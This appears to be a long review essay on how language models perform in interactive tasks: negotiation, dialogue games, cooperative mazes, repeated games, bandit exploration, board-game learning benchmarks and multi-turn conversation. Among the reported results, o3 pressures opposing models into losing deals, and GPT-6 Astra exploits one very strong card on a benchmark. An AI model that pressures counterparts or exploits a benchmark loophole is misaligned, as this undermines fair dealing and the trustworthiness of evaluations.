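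The models rarely accepted a loss when a good deal was available. When none was, o3 sometimes talked or pressured its opponents into accepting a loss. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit in 23 of 200 such negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 19. The published averages imply that neither sold at a loss to any other buyer in these cases. This is the tournament's clearest evidence of persuasion, although it doesn't separate the effect of o3's arguments from that of its offers. It also shows that a model can keep to its limit with some opponents and still break it with a more forceful one.

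### Is accommodating play a result of training to be helpful?

RLHF is the training stage that directly rewards pleasing replies, and a model that has learned to please its user might also try to please the other party in a negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues instead blame models' failures in negotiation on "pre-training objectives" that reward fluency and agreeableness.

Their tournament can't test either explanation because it compares finished models from different companies. Two of its results also count against a simple version of the idea. o3 bargained hardest, even though it is a finished assistant too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in easily as a buyer, but as a seller it did as well as GPT-4.1, whereas a general habit of agreeing should have hurt it in both roles.

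A proper test of RLHF's effect on bargaining would compare how the same model negotiates before and after RLHF. The nearest evidence so far comes from Shapira and colleagues, who found that aligned models predict people's choices in multi-round games less well than base models do, but those models did not bargain themselves.

### Teaching small models to hold out

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, in a pilot. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself, then used GRPO to train them against GPT-4.1, in groups of eight attempts at the same negotiation. They tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

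Imitation raised the share of surplus in completed deals in every case. The 8B buyer's share rose from 22% to 41% against GPT-4.1 and from 11% to 36% against o3-mini. Against GPT-4.1, its deal rate also rose from 54% to 70%, so its average share across all negotiations, counting failed ones as zero, rose from 12% to 28%.

After imitation training, the 14B seller held out too long, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49%. Before the training, it took 39% of the surplus in the deals it made, or 38% counting failed negotiations as zero. Afterwards it got better terms in the deals it made but less surplus overall. The published seller shares after imitation go no higher than 68%, and even at that level it would have averaged only 34% with failures counted as zero.

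Reinforcement learning then undid most of this. The 14B seller closed 99% of its deals again, but its share returned to 40%. The 8B buyer's share against GPT-4.1 fell back to 20%. The paper's explanation is that the reward taught models to close deals. Walking away and accepting a loss both earned no outcome reward, while almost any profitable deal earned some.

This can't be the whole explanation. The outcome part of the reward was the model's share if it made a deal and zero otherwise, so its average was the model's average share in the deals it made multiplied by its deal rate. The 8B buyer averaged 28% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, it could have averaged at most 20%, even if it had closed every deal. Training therefore lowered the outcome reward against the same opponent the model had practised with. The rest of the reward, for valid tool calls and consistent offers,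 may have outweighed the outcome part, or the training may have worked badly.

The reward's lack of a penalty for losses does fit another result. When no worthwhile deal existed, the 8B seller made losing deals with o3-mini in 16 of 400 negotiations before training, in one after imitation and in 26 after reinforcement learning. These counts are small, and the 14B model showed no such pattern. The pilot covers only two model sizes and one training opponent, but it shows that practice over whole negotiations doesn't always produce a better negotiator.

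### Do models break the rules or play badly?

A model can fail at a game because it plays badly or because it breaks the rules. The clembench collection of dialogue games, from the University of Potsdam, distinguishes these two kinds of failure. In Taboo, one of the games, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. A program passes messages between the players, checks that each reply follows the rules and stops the game if a reply breaks them. Usually both players are copies of the same model.

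The overall score, which *Clembench* (2023) introduced, is

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\text{average \% of games played to the end} \times \text{average quality}}{100}.$$

Quality runs from 0 to 100 and counts only the games that the program did not have to stop. So a model that completes 80% of its games and has a quality of 70 scores 56.

Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested nine models on 14 of these games in 30 languages. These are the English results. The last three columns give the clemscores for games in which players must reach an agreement or coordinate:

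| Model | Games completed (%) | Quality | Clemscore | Deal or No Deal | Hot Air Balloon | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 94 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 99 | 99 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 92 | 74 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 74 | 66 | 60 | 48 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87 | 74 | 65 | 84 | 40 | 59 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84 | 66 | 56 | 48 | 51 | 35 |
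| Mistral Large 3 | 80 | 69 | 55 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 68 | 51 | 100 | 17 | 34 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 53 | 40 | 21 | 4 | 13 | 23 |

Every one of these models lost more points through weak play than through breaking the rules. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 68. It would have scored 74 if it had finished all its games at the same quality, and 92 if it had played perfectly in the games it did finish.

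By contrast, *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026) reports that a very small model, Qwen3.5 with two billion parameters, completed only 29% of its games, with a quality score of 42 in those it finished. The paper therefore treats following the rules as the first thing to teach such a model.

The best models have followed the rules well for some time. In *clembench-2024* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo completed 95% of its games but scored only 61 for quality. Claude Opus 4.8 completed about the same share two years later. The set of games changed in between, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but most of the improvement in the best models seems to have come from better play.

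In Deal or No Deal, the players split a set of items while each tries to meet a private target. In Hot Air Balloon they agree on what to throw overboard, and in Clean Up they sort objects together. GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at all three, so a finished assistant can do well at tasks of this kind. But the English scores rest on only 10, 15 and 45 games, and Hakimov and colleagues ran each game once. GPT-5.4 also played against a copy of itself, which hides the weakness GPT-4.1 showed against o3, because a model that gives in too easily will do fine against a partner that gives in just as easily.

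Some low scores probably have little to do with skill at interaction. Gemma 4 scored 17 in English and 97 in German on a game in which one player describes an object for the other to pick out. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45 in English and 98 in Estonian on a game about describing pictures made of symbols. These gaps are more likely to come from differences in the wording of the prompts or in how the program reads replies than from either model communicating so much worse in English.

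### What counts as a poor result?

One way to judge bargaining is against optimal play. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has models negotiate supply contracts and compares their play with a calculated optimum, in which rational players agree within two rounds whenever a worthwhile deal exists. Delay costs money in those negotiations, so a model that haggles for seven rounds wastes money. In the tournament, delay cost nothing, and haggling for about seven rounds helped Gemini 2.5 Pro get a good price. Long haggling can therefore look like a strength or a weakness, depending on whether delay costs money in the game.

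Even the ideal deal rate isn't obvious. As Bergemann and colleagues note, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are private, no voluntary and self-financing set of trading rules can secure every worthwhile deal between self-interested players. The 2% of deals that o3 missed as a buyer may therefore not have been mistakes. Shares of the surplus are an even weaker measure of absolute skill. They always add up to 100%, so if all five models became equally better at bargaining, their average share would stay the same.

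Models can also be judged against human behaviour. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), Oh, Aghazada and colleagues tested models in nine bargaining settings, including ones with deception or a monopoly, and found that their strategies often diverged from what people prefer. That matters for a model that bargains on someone's behalf, but a strategy people dislike may still earn more. Comparisons between studies also need care. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites a reproduction of an earlier negotiation benchmark in which the results depended on the choice of model and the set-up.

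Neither standard shows whether skill at static tasks carries over to interaction. That requires comparing a model's interactive score with its static score. Hakimov and colleagues did this roughly, by comparing how five models ranked on the English games and on other tests. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they agree on half of all pairs and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.6 between the games and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chat replies, and 0.4 between the games and GPQA Diamond, the science test. A tau of 0.4 means that seven of the ten pairs of models came in the same order.

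With five models, these figures could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 did almost equally well on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, scoring 90 and 93, but their clemscores for dialogue games were 65 and 92. The tests differ in subject as well as format, so the gap can't be attributed to interaction alone.

### The same maze, alone and with a partner

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compared how 32 models solved mazes alone and with a copy of themselves. The mazes were six-by-six grids with about 30% of the cells blocked and a shortest route of seven to nine steps. In the first condition, the model saw the whole maze. In the second, it saw two maps of the maze, each with a different half of the cells hidden, and had to combine them. In the third, two copies of the model received one half-hidden map each and had to find the route by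 talking. They could write in any format but had to agree on every move.

The second condition makes the design useful because it shows how much difficulty comes from splitting the information over two maps, without a partner to talk to. About a third of the models did noticeably worse in that condition than with a single map.

The score gives credit for getting part of the way:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a-b}{a},$$

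where $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. Half the models were nearly perfect with the whole maze, but virtually all did reliably worse when they had to work with their own copy. Small models made by distillation, which trains them to imitate a larger model, often suffered most.

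Many failures began with a misunderstanding. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. Neither copy noticed at first because the start and goal lay on the diagonal, where the order makes no difference. o3 avoided such misunderstandings by opening with a full description of its coordinate system, its map and the information it needed. GPT-4.1 mini could also solve mazes alone, but in its opening message it explained only what the symbols meant.

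The opening message also mattered in mixed pairs. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without o3. o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote the message, so it could not have given them the answer.

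This is good evidence that 2025 models performed worse in pairs than alone. Davidson and colleagues call the gap a blind spot in current training, but they did not test whether different training would change it. Some of the gap may also come from the number of steps. A model working alone can plan the whole route and then review it, while a pair has to agree on at least seven moves, any of which can go wrong.

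Solo mazes are no longer much of a test for strong models. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a study of how models work with people, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 50 of its solo mazes in the lowest average time recorded, and Qwen 3.8 27B solved 49. Any difficulty such models have with a partner would therefore have to come from working together.

Part of that difficulty lies in deciding what to tell a partner. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show why naming the best move may not be enough. In one of their examples, Alice knows $b_1$ and $b_3$ and Bob knows $b_2$, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. They have to choose between two actions, and the probability that the first is correct is

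$$\frac12 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1b_2 + 0.10\,b_1b_2b_3.$$

If they tell each other only which action they favour, Bob always repeats Alice's first choice, because his own information can make him less confident in it but never reverse it. Alice learns nothing from his reply and sticks to her choice, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If Bob instead reports his probability, Alice can work out $b_2$ from it and choose as well as if she knew everything.

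They then tested both kinds of message with language models in the mazes. Asking the models for probabilities often worked no better than asking for a single move, because the stated probabilities were unreliable. When the researchers corrected the probabilities to match how often such estimates had been right, all the models tested performed better.

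## Do models adapt as a game or task goes on?

Until recently, language models adapted poorly during a game. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite option even when its partner was clearly alternating between options, small open models settled on an option before trying the others, and leading models replayed a board game 30 times without improving. Models from autumn 2026 do much better on some of these tests. How a model stores what it has learned also makes a large difference. Changing this raised one model's score on unfamiliar games from 63% to 99% without further training.

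### Reading a partner over ten rounds

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games against each other. Each game had two players, each with two options, and lasted ten rounds. Before every round, the model's prompt gave the rules and all the earlier moves, and the model output its choice as a single token. The models did well when they only had to pursue their own interests and badly when they had to coordinate.

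In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The table gives GPT-4's points first and its partner's second. It uses the standard payoffs, as in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026). The payoffs in Akata and colleagues' games followed the same pattern.

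| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| GPT-4 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every round after it. This earned GPT-4 nothing in round one and 45 points over the next nine rounds, whereas cooperating in those nine would have earned 27. Akata and colleagues call this behaviour unforgiving, but it is the best way to score points against a partner that never retaliates. When they told GPT-4 the partner's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round three. The game is therefore weak evidence of a failure to adapt, and it does not support the idea that training a model to be helpful makes it give in to everyone.

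The Battle of the Sexes is a better test, because here a stubborn player loses points. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Suppose GPT-4 prefers football and the payoffs are:

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picks football | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4 picks ballet | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

People who play this game repeatedly tend to take turns. Akata and colleagues scripted a partner that did the same, starting with GPT-4's preferred option, football. GPT-4 kept choosing football, so the two coordinated only every other round. With these payoffs, GPT-4 would earn 15 points over ten rounds, compared with 25 if it took turns. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the currency made no difference.

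When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round five onwards, and from round three when it was predicting moves in a game between two other players. When Akata and colleagues had it make this prediction before choosing its own move, it started taking turns in round six. If it had picked football until then, it would have earned 21 points. In the journal version, which has the same title, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) added games with real people and again found that this kind of prompt improved scores and coordination.

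The one-token format may explain much of the failure. A model that has to answer immediately can't write down a prediction and then work out the best reply to it, as a reasoning model would without being asked. Akata and colleagues had no earlier version of GPT-4 for comparison, so they couldn't test whether post-training had made it less adaptable.

These models are now more than three years old, and newer ones probably do better. *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models often beat people at games that require reasoning about what others will think, and adapted to some kinds of competition. GPT-5.4's nearly perfect scores in cooperative dialogue games also suggest improvement, although its partner was a copy of itself.

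### How a greedy player gets stuck

Adapting also requires exploration, which means trying options of unknown value to learn about them. The standard test is the bandit problem. A player has several slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates, and tries to win as much as possible in a fixed number of pulls.

Suppose machine A gives one point 40% of the time and machine B 60% of the time. A greedy player tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. The table shows an unlucky start, in which A gives a point on its first pull and B doesn't.

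| Pull | Machine | Payout | Average of A | Average of B | A with bonus | B with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.18 |
| 3 | A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.67 |

The greedy player will never play B again, because A has paid out once and its average can't fall to zero. This start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The player then loses an average of 0.2 points per pull, which adds up to almost 10 points over 50 pulls. Researchers use the term "regret" for this loss relative to always playing the best machine.

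The last two columns show how the upper confidence bound rule (UCB) escapes. It plays the machine with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average payout of machine $a$ so far, $n_a$ the number of times the player has pulled it, and $t$ the total number of pulls so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows for a machine that the player neglects and shrinks for one that the player keeps using. Here UCB makes the same choices as the greedy player for four pulls, but on the fifth it returns to B.

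### Stating the right rule and not following it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's open Gemma 2 models on bandit problems with ten machines and 50 pulls. The models read their past choices and payouts as text and could reason in writing before each pull. Averaged over 64 bandit problems, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried only 6.5 of the ten machines, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried four. They tried hardly any new machines after the first ten pulls. Without written reasoning, each model tried about a quarter of the machines.

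The smallest model also tended to copy whichever choice appeared most often in its history, even when that choice earned low rewards. Schmied and colleagues attribute this tendency to supervised pretraining, which produces the base model. The largest model mostly did not do this, but it remained greedy.

In a further test, Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each machine's value and choose accordingly. It identified the right machine in 87% of its calculations. Yet even when the calculation was correct, it made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the right one in only 21%. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.) They counted a choice as greedy if the machine had the highest value among those already tried, but not overall. This mistake is possible only while some machines remain untried, so in most of these cases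 the model failed to try a new machine even after working out that it should.

They then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on whole bandit games, using the payouts as rewards. Regret fell for both. The share of machines that the smallest model tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it was 12 percentage points higher than before training. Adding one point of reward for each machine the model hadn't tried before increased exploration more, raising the share from about 50% to 70%.

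Training on a game with an opponent produced larger gains. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the smallest model's average result against an opponent that moves at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a program that plays optimally, its average rose from −0.95 to 0, as the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing. The model needed a list of legal moves to play this well.

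Imitation worked even better on the bandits. Schmied and colleagues had UCB play 32,000 games and trained the smallest model to copy its choices. The model's regret was then close to UCB's. This was ordinary supervised training on fixed examples, so such training can teach exploration if the examples contain it. The usual instruction-tuning data contains few cases of someone trying an inferior option to learn about it.

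Doing the exploring for the model also helped. When a script tried every machine once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's performance without extra training. The model could use the information well, though it didn't gather it on its own. All these models are small by current standards, and Schmied and colleagues didn't compare versions from before and after post-training. The results support the weak form of the thesis, that models lack practice at exploring, but don't test the strong form.

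### Replaying a board game

A bandit problem has a simple solution that may be in a model's training data. The research group Epoch AI wanted a game that models were unlikely to have been trained on, and chose *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness. In its test, EBR-bench, a model repeatedly plays the opening part of the game. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 possible objectives. The model gets the rulebook, a card database and a place to keep notes, and is told that only its final playthroughs count.

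Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives an expert human player completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than their predecessors from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Their main tactical weakness was managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, which allows 15 rounds per day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds, and random play takes 3.5. They also explored too little, as the Gemma models did with the slot machines. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may be worth twice as many objectives as the weakest. There are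 32 deck types by a coarse count, but models used their most frequent choice in at least half of the playthroughs they had for learning, and sometimes in all of them.

A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble using good advice as well as having poor notes. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better way to measure learning, introduced in late July. In one run, the model gets eight practice playthroughs and then two that are scored. In another, it gets only the two scored playthroughs and is told to score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is the difference between the two runs, using the better scored playthrough from each. This separates learning from initial skill, which a high final score alone can't do. For example, *AI systems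 are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports that models now win over 90% of games at the card game's easiest setting, when months earlier they could barely beat it, but such a rise between models needn't involve any learning during play.

Learning scores were zero or negative in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 isn't on that list, so its gain may depend on the version of the test.

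For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out, and let them play for up to 60 hours. It measured learning by comparing the players' last two playthroughs with their first two. The players knew that their first playthroughs wouldn't count, so the comparison could exaggerate their improvement, though Epoch AI saw nobody waste an early game.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very strong card, which let it avoid most of the difficulties with fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure general learning rather than the discovery of one trick. But finding and exploiting a trick that earlier models overlooked is also a kind of adaptation, and many real tasks have no rule against it.

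### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, tests models on a series of small turn-based games without telling them the rules. The model has to find out by acting what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. At launch, GPT-5.4 had the best score, 0.3%, on the leaderboard reposted by Elektrine. The later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached 7.8% and 30.2%, according to OpenAI figures collected by the software company Vellum.

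ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported scores of up to 99.9%. It tested the model with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, made for the provider's own system, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. These are the scores for different amounts of reasoning:

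| Reasoning effort | Notes only (%) | Reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra solved nearly everything at any level of reasoning effort when its earlier reasoning was preserved. When it had only its notes, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, though it did better with no reasoning than with a little.

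Before launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline excludes people who failed to finish the level, so Astra's lead over people in general is probably larger.

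When ARC-AGI-3 launched, momom2 argued in *momom2's shortform* that ARC Prize had chosen scoring measures that guaranteed high human scores and punished anything slightly worse. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as the baseline, which rewarded luck, and later changed it to reflect more typical play. Scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable, but the change is very unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to almost 100%.

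Astra's result shows that a model can explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and use them efficiently. But these games have fixed rules and no partner with its own goals, so they don't test the skill GPT-4 lacked in the Battle of the Sexes.

### Memory, context and frozen weights

Both columns of Astra's scores come from the same model with the same training. At maximum effort, they differ by 36 points, entirely because of what the model could retain from one move to the next. A researcher who had seen only the first column might have blamed Astra's training for a shortfall that better memory removes.

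The length of the context, the text a model can take into account at once, also matters in EBR-bench. When a conversation gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary. Epoch AI compared summarising after 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context was about 90% full. With the earlier summaries, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences are as large as the whole benefit most leading models got from practice in October.

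Generality Labs, an outside auditor that Epoch AI hired, found that models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in them. It suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. The low scores in July therefore reflect how models performed without this help, and the same models might have learned something with a better set-up.

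Another possible cause is that a model's weights stay frozen while it plays in these tests. Unlike a person, whose brain changes with practice, the model can learn only from text that it rereads later. This may limit how much it can learn from long experience. But frozen weights can't explain why models failed to improve in July and succeeded a few months later, because the later models' weights were frozen too.

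Training is therefore likely part of the explanation, though static rewards aren't necessarily to blame. In July, Epoch AI suggested that models were still limited by what they had trained on, and that AI companies probably hadn't prioritized games like this. If so, the models lacked relevant practice, which fits the weak form of the thesis. But neither EBR-bench nor ARC-AGI-3 compares versions of the same model that were trained differently, so the recent gains could have come from practice on long interactive tasks, greater general ability or better note-taking.

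## Is the interactive ability missing, or present but unused?

When models lose accuracy in conversation, much of the loss comes from failing to use abilities they have. Researchers have recovered a large part of the lost accuracy by rewriting the conversation, deleting the model's own earlier replies, changing the format of the exchange or adding a little training. These results mostly concern tasks that the model could already solve from a single message. They are weaker evidence about skills that single-message tasks never test, such as finding out what a user hasn't said.

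### Three explanations

In the problem about Josh's house sale, a model might calculate the profit correctly when one message gives all the facts, but incorrectly when the facts arrive over four messages. It may never have learned to handle a task that arrives in pieces. It may be able to handle one, but tend to answer immediately and then build on that answer. Or the conversation may not contain enough information, in which case no model could do better.

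These explanations imply different remedies. A missing skill should take substantial training to build, while a small change to the model's input or a short course of training should be enough to change a habit. If the problem is missing information, none of these will help, because only the user can supply it.

Some of the failures in games looked like unused ability. GPT-4 could predict that its partner in the Battle of the Sexes would alternate, but acted on that prediction only when it had to state it first. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found something similar with clarifying questions in models that process both images and text. Their questions were usually accurate, but strong models such as o3 rarely chose to ask any.

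### Is the information missing?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the main problem lies in what users leave unsaid. They split performance into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_{I} P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C).$$

$C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ is a possible user intention, and $R$ is the reply. $P(I\mid C)$ is the probability that the model infers $I$ from the conversation, and $P(R\mid I)$ is the probability that it then produces $R$. For example, a model that infers the right intention 60% of the time and then solves the request 90% of the time succeeds in about 54% of conversations.

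Liu and colleagues argue that models are still good at carrying out a task but fail at working out what the user wants. Users with different intentions can write the same words, so the model assumes what an average user would want. Liu and colleagues call this early guess rational, because training for helpfulness rewards provisional answers and RLHF often penalises evasive ones. They conclude that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, since no model can recover information that the user never gave.

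Their explanation for early guessing fits the earlier calculation, in which guessing often earned more than asking if only the first reply counted. But they didn't compare models with different training, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

The argument about missing information holds for the opening turns, since nobody can calculate Josh's profit before learning what he paid for the house. But by the end of a failed sharded conversation, the user has revealed every piece of information. Laban and colleagues found that models did almost as well when given the same pieces in one message as when given the original instruction.

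The end of a sharded conversation differs from that single message mainly because it also contains the model's own replies. Extra text can distract a model, but it can't remove information. If $U$ stands for the user's messages, $A$ for the model's replies and $H$ for entropy, here the remaining uncertainty about what the user wants, then

$$H(I\mid U,A)\;\le\; H(I\mid U).$$

If the user's messages fully specify the request, they still do when the model's replies come between them. Liu and colleagues concede that the model "usually has access to the raw information".

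Their formula also assumes that once the model has identified what the user wants, the rest of the conversation doesn't affect how well it does the task. The RECAP experiment is evidence against this, because restating every requirement in the last message didn't bring GPT-4o back to its single-message score.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one possible meaning, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack facts needed for the answer. For example, a question about Josh's profit is clear even if it omits the price of the house. Knowing how the user tends to express himself wouldn't reveal that price, so "intention" isn't quite the right word for what is missing.

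### A 60% loss that was really a 39% loss

To support their claim about scale, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the original sharded results and reported a relative loss of about 60% for models of every size. But 60% is roughly the share of performance that the models kept. The last column of the original table gives each model's SHARDED score divided by its FULL score, averaged over the tasks. These ratios range from 50.5% to 66.1%, with a mean of 61%, so the average loss was 39%. The table's caption describes the ratios as drops, which could explain the mistake.

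The losses in Liu and colleagues' own experiment were 36%, 38% and 47%, so they varied and were all well below 60%. The Decoder reported a somewhat smaller loss for newer models, which also suggests some progress.

Training might still help even if every model showed the same loss. Liu and colleagues point out that the models had all learned from similar data with similar methods, so they could share a weakness that different training would remove. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li et al. (2026) rewarded models both for correct answers and for declining to answer when that was justified. This raised the share of performance the models kept in conversation from 62.6% to 75.1%.

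### Rewriting the conversation

Liu and colleagues' remedy works better than you would expect from their theory. They put a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks. Five examples per task were enough, and they didn't change any model's weights.

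They tested this on the four pass-or-fail tasks, with five runs of each instruction and the pieces in a logical order. These are the average scores:

| Model | Whole instruction | Split over turns | Split, with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

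(The paper prints 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on whole instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

Two simpler remedies did little for GPT-4o-mini. Summarising the conversation brought its score to 54.7, and Mem0, which stores facts about the user and retrieves them later, brought it to 56.5. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

The mediator gets the facts of each task only from the conversation, so its success is further evidence that the conversation contained them. Its rules are also quite general. In the published example, the rules are to collect the details the user gave, put them in a sensible order, and ignore the assistant's replies. Liu and colleagues describe the rules as a profile of how a particular user communicates, but the test has only one kind of simulated user. Leaving out the assistant's replies may account for much of the mediator's success.

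### The model's own replies

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, tested the effect of those replies directly. They took finished conversations with an original Qwen2.5 model and had it write the last answer again, once with the conversation intact and once with all its earlier replies deleted. The user's messages stayed the same. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Own replies kept | Own replies deleted |
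|---|---|---|
| Calls to a program's functions | 16.8 | 54.5 |
| Database queries | 38.2 | 43.2 |
| School mathematics | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| Python code | 74.4 | 79.9 |

Deleting the model's replies raised its accuracy on function calls by 38 points, although the model had learned nothing new. Accuracy was still well below the 82% that Qwen2.5 7B scored on whole instructions, so the replies were not the only cause of the loss. The gain on code is only nine problems out of 164 and could be chance.

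A model's earlier replies can keep it too cautious to answer, just as they can keep it stuck on a wrong guess. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 48 tasks and found 34 cases in which a model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and 5 in which it succeeded only with them. Mistral 7B often kept asking for more information at the last turn if its earlier requests were still in view, but answered if they weren't.

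In other experiments the replies also matter, but their effect varies. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that deleting the replies helped all six video models it tested, by 2 to 12 points, but explained only part of their loss. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced the assistant's replies with neutral text, which improved some conversations and harmed others. The harm is unsurprising, since a model can't "make the second paragraph shorter" without seeing it. But such requests may be less common than they seem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, models often answered about as well with a reduced history.

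### Teaching a model from its own single-message answers

A developer could also train the model to handle an ordinary conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) did this in two stages, using the model's own answers to single messages as the standard.

The first stage is instruction tuning on conversations made from school mathematics problems, which GPT-4o splits into pieces. Every example reply before the last withholds an answer. Early replies only say that more information is needed, because the pieces given so far don't show what is missing. Later replies may ask for a specific fact, but only if a judge model confirms that the fact is necessary and still to come. The last reply is a correct solution that the model itself wrote when given all the pieces in one message.

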